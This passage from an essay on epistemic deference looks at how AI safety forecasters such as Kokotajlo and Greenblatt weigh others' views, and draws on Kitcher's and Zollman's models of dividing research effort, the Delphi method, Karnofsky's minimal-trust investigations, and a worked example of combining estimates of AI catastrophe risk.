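Kokotajlo gave a similar account of one input to his August 2026 forecast. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that AI's boost to programmers' speed was doubling about every three and a half months. He used a doubling time of five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, whom he respects and who thought the growth was slower. He knows both of them, but he disclosed the deference, and it made his timelines longer. It's unclear whether a stranger with equally good reasons would have moved him as far.

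Some readers thought the team members deferred to each other too little. One pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for AGI hadn't moved closer together, although Kokotajlo's median was less than two and a half years away. One of the forecasters agreed that this was causing "angst" and that they should discuss it more. Another reader preferred that they keep their different views without pressure to conform.

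Published forecasts can also make someone look less modest than they are. In his reply to Ord, Greenblatt said he usually states probabilities close to his own view before deferring, so that other people don't defer to a number that already contains deference. Deferring would make his forecast a bit wider and its median later, though he thought the difference was small. Judging only from his published forecasts, you would underestimate how much weight he gives other people's opinions.

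## How can a group defer and still think independently?

When Greenblatt publishes a forecast close to his own view, most of the benefit goes to other people, who get an opinion they haven't already counted. Deferring usually makes a person more accurate but gives the group nothing new. Lewis concedes that modesty could therefore be parasitic. This is a free-rider problem, because people who defer benefit from work they leave to others. If everyone waited to hear what others believed, nobody would find new evidence or discover that the experts were wrong.

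Months of reading may barely change a modest person's answer, as the newcomer with nine peers at 25% found, so someone who cared only about being accurate could reasonably skip the reading. But if all nine peers had reasoned that way, the newcomer would have had no 25% estimate to defer to.

Lewis would let people investigate one view while believing another, as the economist Scott Sumner does. Sumner tries to reach conclusions about macroeconomics independently of the consensus and calls this the role of a "worker ant". He still thinks that an economist who became dictator should carry out the consensus policy, because an outsider would have no reason to favour Sumner's view over a rival's.

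Lewis also imagines different people doing the two jobs. Eccentric, overconfident people would look for new ideas, and more sober people would decide how much each idea is worth. This works only if everyone else knows which job a person is doing. Otherwise readers may adopt the overconfident people's probabilities along with their ideas. Garfinkel thought many readers had done this with Yudkowsky.

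### Working on the less likely answer

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) describes a hypothetical group of chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. They all agree that X-rays are more likely to work, so they all use X-rays. But only the models would have worked, so they never find the structure.

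The chemists are right about the odds, but each extra person on the same method adds less than the one before. In one of Kitcher's versions, n people using a method succeed with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the chance of success with unlimited workers and k measures how quickly extra workers help. If at most one of the methods can work, the best number of people out of N to put on the better method is

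n = N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂) / 2k.

Suppose there are 20 chemists, p is 60% for X-rays and 30% for models, and k is 0.2. (These figures are invented.) If all 20 use X-rays, they have a 59% chance of finding the structure. If 12 use X-rays and eight build models, the chance is 79%, because the last eight chemists would add only about four percentage points by using X-rays but add 24 by building models.

All 20 chemists can defer to the same experts about the odds and still divide up the work, even if none of them believes that models are the better method. Kitcher points out that selfish chemists might do so without being told. If everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of a prize, some will move to the less crowded method. With the same figures, they settle at 15 and five, which gives a 76% chance of success.

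This fails if a method needs a critical mass of people before it makes progress. A chemist who switches alone then achieves nothing, so no one switches. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory head who can move a whole team at once. In AI safety, a funder could do the same by paying several people for some years to develop a view that the funder thinks is probably wrong.

Kitcher also gives the real example of continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous proofs that no force was strong enough to move continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, went on developing the theory. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for their stubbornness, even if it was unreasonable given the evidence they had. But a few chemists also kept working on phlogiston, which turned out not to exist. A community that supports unpopular ideas has to accept that it will waste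 most of that effort.

### When does it help to talk less?

A group can also stay divided because its members don't hear about each other's results. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* describes four medical researchers choosing between a familiar treatment and a new one that is better. Their credences that the new one is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment they favour, so only two test the new one. There is a 16% chance that both get misleading results.

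If all four hear about both results, their credences fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Nobody tests the new treatment again, and work on the old one can't reveal the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had known only her own result, her credence would have stayed at 0.56 and she would have run another experiment.

In Zollman's simulations, groups in which each researcher heard from only two neighbours found the better treatment more often than groups in which everyone heard everything, but they took much longer. Stubbornness can also keep a group from abandoning an idea. But *transient diversity* quotes a warning from Zollman's later work that combining stubbornness with limited information is worse than either alone, because people then take too long to agree.

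In Zollman's simulations, the advantage of talking less depended on the two treatments being almost equally effective, so the simulations don't show that AI safety researchers should talk to each other less. His better treatment worked 50.1% of the time and the other 50%. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with different numbers. With six researchers, raising 50.1% to 51% cut the advantage of talking less to about two percentage points, and at 53% it disappeared.

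The advantage also shrinks in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, groups that shared everything were right 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average. Groups that shared only with neighbours were always right but took 1,977 rounds. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that talking less helps only when there are few researchers, little data and hardly any difference between the options. Even then, they think it is better to recruit more people, collect more data, or get people to test options they don't currently favour.

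Experiments with people give another reason for caution. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) describes a simulation by Lazer and Friedman in which less connected groups could do better on complex problems. When Mason and Watts tested this with real people, the more connected groups did better. One difference was that people copied their neighbours only partly, which the simulation hadn't allowed for.

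Whom people talk to may matter more than how much they talk. In *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds*, Stein, Cruz and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 honest and perfectly rational people who each started with one piece of evidence. Most of the evidence pointed to the truth, but some of it was misleading. When people met others regardless of their opinions, sharing a lot of evidence led everyone to the truth. When they mostly met people who already agreed with them, sharing a lot gave the worst results, because those with misleading evidence shared it with one another and the group split into two camps. Even then, people on average ended up better informed than they had started.

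All these models are about questions that further work eventually answers, so they apply better to choosing research projects than to estimating p(doom). If every AI safety researcher abandons a technique after two disappointing experiments, nobody will learn whether the experiments were misleading. Researchers can prevent this by continuing to test unpopular techniques while still sharing their results with each other.

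### Two numbers and a name

If Beatrice had reported her own 0.4 for the oak tree along with her adjusted 0.6, Charlie could have avoided counting Adam's view twice. Preventing this double-counting is the main reason to report an independent impression alongside an all-things-considered view. The gap between the two numbers also shows how much the speaker has deferred.

Working out two numbers takes some effort, and people may quote only the more dramatic one, as happened to Hinton. A harder problem is that you may not know what your independent impression is. Greenblatt said in March 2026 that he finds it hard to fully separate deference from his own view, because that view comes from talking to a wide range of people. So his published probabilities reduce the risk of an information cascade but don't remove it.

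Deference can look like reasoning, as with Benson-Tilsen's reasons for working on decision theory. A commenter on Clarke's *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022) warned that people who hear technical reasons why AI is some number of years away may just use them as an excuse to trust the speaker. Clarke admitted to having often done this. The speaker also may not know the counterarguments or may not mention them.

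Clarke's own advice is easier to follow. People who haven't formed their own view of AI timelines should say whom they are deferring to and how, and anyone who asks for a date should also ask how the other person got it. For example, you might say that you spent half an hour putting your own numbers into Cotra's model and got 2030, but haven't read enough to know whether you accept its assumptions. Or you might say that you have no view and don't know whom to trust.

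Another commenter remembered more than a dozen people saying in 2018 that AI would soon reach a certain threshold. They had heard it from clever people they trusted. The commenter asked a couple of those people, who had heard it from others, and eventually traced the claim to Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. He was right, and AI reached the threshold about a year later. Deferring to him had worked, but a listener could have mistaken his one opinion for a dozen independent ones. If people had named him as the source from the start, nobody would have needed to trace the claim.

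Naming your source can be embarrassing, and the same commenter found that people often didn't answer when asked. It may also make popular sources more popular, because a newcomer who hears Cotra's name ten times could decide she is the person to follow. Saying how much of her work you have checked makes this less likely.

### Estimates before discussion

Groups can keep people's first impressions independent by collecting them before anyone speaks. In the Delphi method, a coordinator privately asks each person for an estimate, shows the group an anonymous summary, and lets people revise their answers over several rounds.

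*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999) reviewed studies of how well Delphi works. Delphi groups did better than a simple combination of people's separate answers in 12 studies, worse in two, and tied in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one, and tied in two. This is encouraging, though a count of studies doesn't show how large the improvement was. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods, and it warned that the laboratory versions differ from the original technique.

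A group can collect private estimates and still hold discussions, which are good for the people who take part. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (Pilgrim and Becker, 2024) reanalysed 2,236 trials from six earlier papers. In 90% of trials, people's answers moved closer together. In open discussions, and in networks where everyone had the same number of contacts, people who revised their estimates were more likely to improve than to get worse, even when the group's average got worse. But in a network with one dominant person, people who revised did no better than chance when the average got worse. People who were usually among the most accurate also benefited from discussion.

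A group should record everyone's first estimate before they talk. Anyone who later wants to count independent opinions can use the first estimates, and members can use their revised ones to make decisions. This requires little more than an extra form, and it could have settled the argument over whether memos influenced the answers at the February 2026 summit. But the first estimates won't be independent if everyone has already read the same forecasts.

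### Checking one claim to the bottom

People still have to decide whose estimates to use. A LessWrong writer said in March 2026 that forming another opinion on AI timelines seemed pointless because so many cleverer people had already studied them. Only half joking, the writer considered assigning a forecaster to each face of a die, rolling it, and planning a career around the result.

Somebody would still have to choose the six forecasters, though. That choice could favour people with good records, such as superforecasters, or people with inside information, such as the heads of AI companies. The writer concluded that no way of deferring is neutral and that deferring well requires serious thought about AI. Thinking endlessly about whom to trust had felt humble and rigorous to the writer, but it had also been a way to avoid forming a view.

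Nobody has time to study everything, so Karnofsky's *Minimal-trust investigations* recommends occasionally investigating one narrow question without relying on anyone's judgment, until you can keep up with the experts on it. His main example is from his early years at GiveWell, when he helped check whether giving people insecticide-treated bednets is a cheap way to prevent malaria. A respected review of the trials estimated that the nets saved 5.6 lives a year for every 1,000 children protected.

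Karnofsky read the review and many of the trials behind it. In some trials, researchers had visited homes daily or weekly to make sure people used the nets, which charities don't do. The latest trial had finished in 2001, and none had tested the long-lasting nets that charities now hand out. People also told him that malaria fell wherever charities distributed nets, but in at least one case the figures were estimates that already assumed nets reduce malaria, so they weren't evidence that nets work.

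The case for bednets held up fairly well, but Karnofsky says his other investigations of charities generally left him with more doubts. He estimates that 99% of what he believes still relies on trust, because these investigations take so long.

Checking a small part of a subject yourself is mainly useful for deciding whom to trust on the rest. Karnofsky investigates one part, looks for people who reason well about it, and then gives their opinions more weight on everything else. For example, a reader who checked only the estimate of algorithmic progress in Cotra's timelines report would have found that the evidence was thin and that she had warned readers about it. That reader would have had reason to doubt her predicted date but trust her honesty.

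The method can mislead you if you misunderstand the part you check, or if the best expert on the whole subject is weak on that part. It can also offend people. One reader suggested that effective altruists investigate each other's analyses and use Karnofsky's name for the practice, because criticising respected people can otherwise look like an accusation.

### From 3% to 11%, or perhaps 4%

In a hypothetical example, Gita studies AI risk for a few months and writes down 3% as her probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Ten colleagues then each tell her 25%. If she treats all 11 people as equally good judges with separate opinions, she averages their estimates and gets 23%.

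Gita asks her colleagues where their numbers came from. Two worked theirs out themselves, and the other eight took theirs from the same two forecasters, who both say 25%. She has therefore heard from four sources, not ten. Averaging their estimates with her own 3% gives 20.6%.

Pilgrim and Becker give a formula for the best weight to put on your own estimate when your errors are independent of the group's:

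own weight = group's variance / (own variance + group's variance).

If all five people are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the average of the other four estimates has a quarter of the variance of Gita's, so the weight on her own estimate is 0.25/1.25, or 20%, the same as in a plain average of all five. The other four have probably read the same papers, but so has Gita, so she has no reason to give her own estimate more weight than any of theirs.

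Gita then finds a panel of 30 forecasters who don't work on AI safety. Their average answer to the same question is 1%. She guesses that the correlation between people's errors is 0.5 within each group and zero between the groups. By the formula for the effective number of opinions, her group of five is worth about 1.7 independent people and the panel about 1.9. Because these numbers are so close, she weights the two groups' averages equally and arrives at 10.8%.

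Before doing the sum, she writes down her weights so that she can't choose them to get an answer she likes. Afterwards she tries some others:

| What Gita counts | Plain average | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Herself and all ten colleagues | 23.0% | 21.2% |
| Herself and the four sources | 20.6% | 17.2% |
| The same five people, with a quarter of the weight on the panel | 15.7% | 8.9% |
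| The same five people, with half the weight on the panel | 10.8% | 4.4% |
| The same five people, with three-quarters of the weight on the panel | 5.9% | 2.1% |
| The same five people and 30 separate panellists | 3.8% | 1.5% |

The last row makes the first row's mistake in the opposite direction, because it counts 30 people who think alike as 30 separate opinions. But the three rows above it are all hard to rule out. Gita could defend any figure from about 2% to 16%, depending on how much she trusts the panel and how she combines the numbers.

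Her own research hardly affects the result. If her independent impression had been 10% instead of 3%, the result would have risen only from 10.8% to 11.5%. But moving the panel's weight from a quarter to three-quarters changes the plain average by almost ten percentage points. If she has time for one minimal-trust investigation, she should therefore pick a claim that the panel and the two forecasters disagree about, and check which side has better reasons.

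Until then, she can tell people that her own reading suggests 3%, that she would say about 11% after counting two forecasters, two colleagues and an outside panel, and that the 11% depends heavily on how much she trusts the panel. Her 3% helps the group most, because nobody else could have supplied it. If three of the eight colleagues who borrowed their 25% now form their own impressions, the next newcomer will have eight opinions from inside the group to count instead of five.
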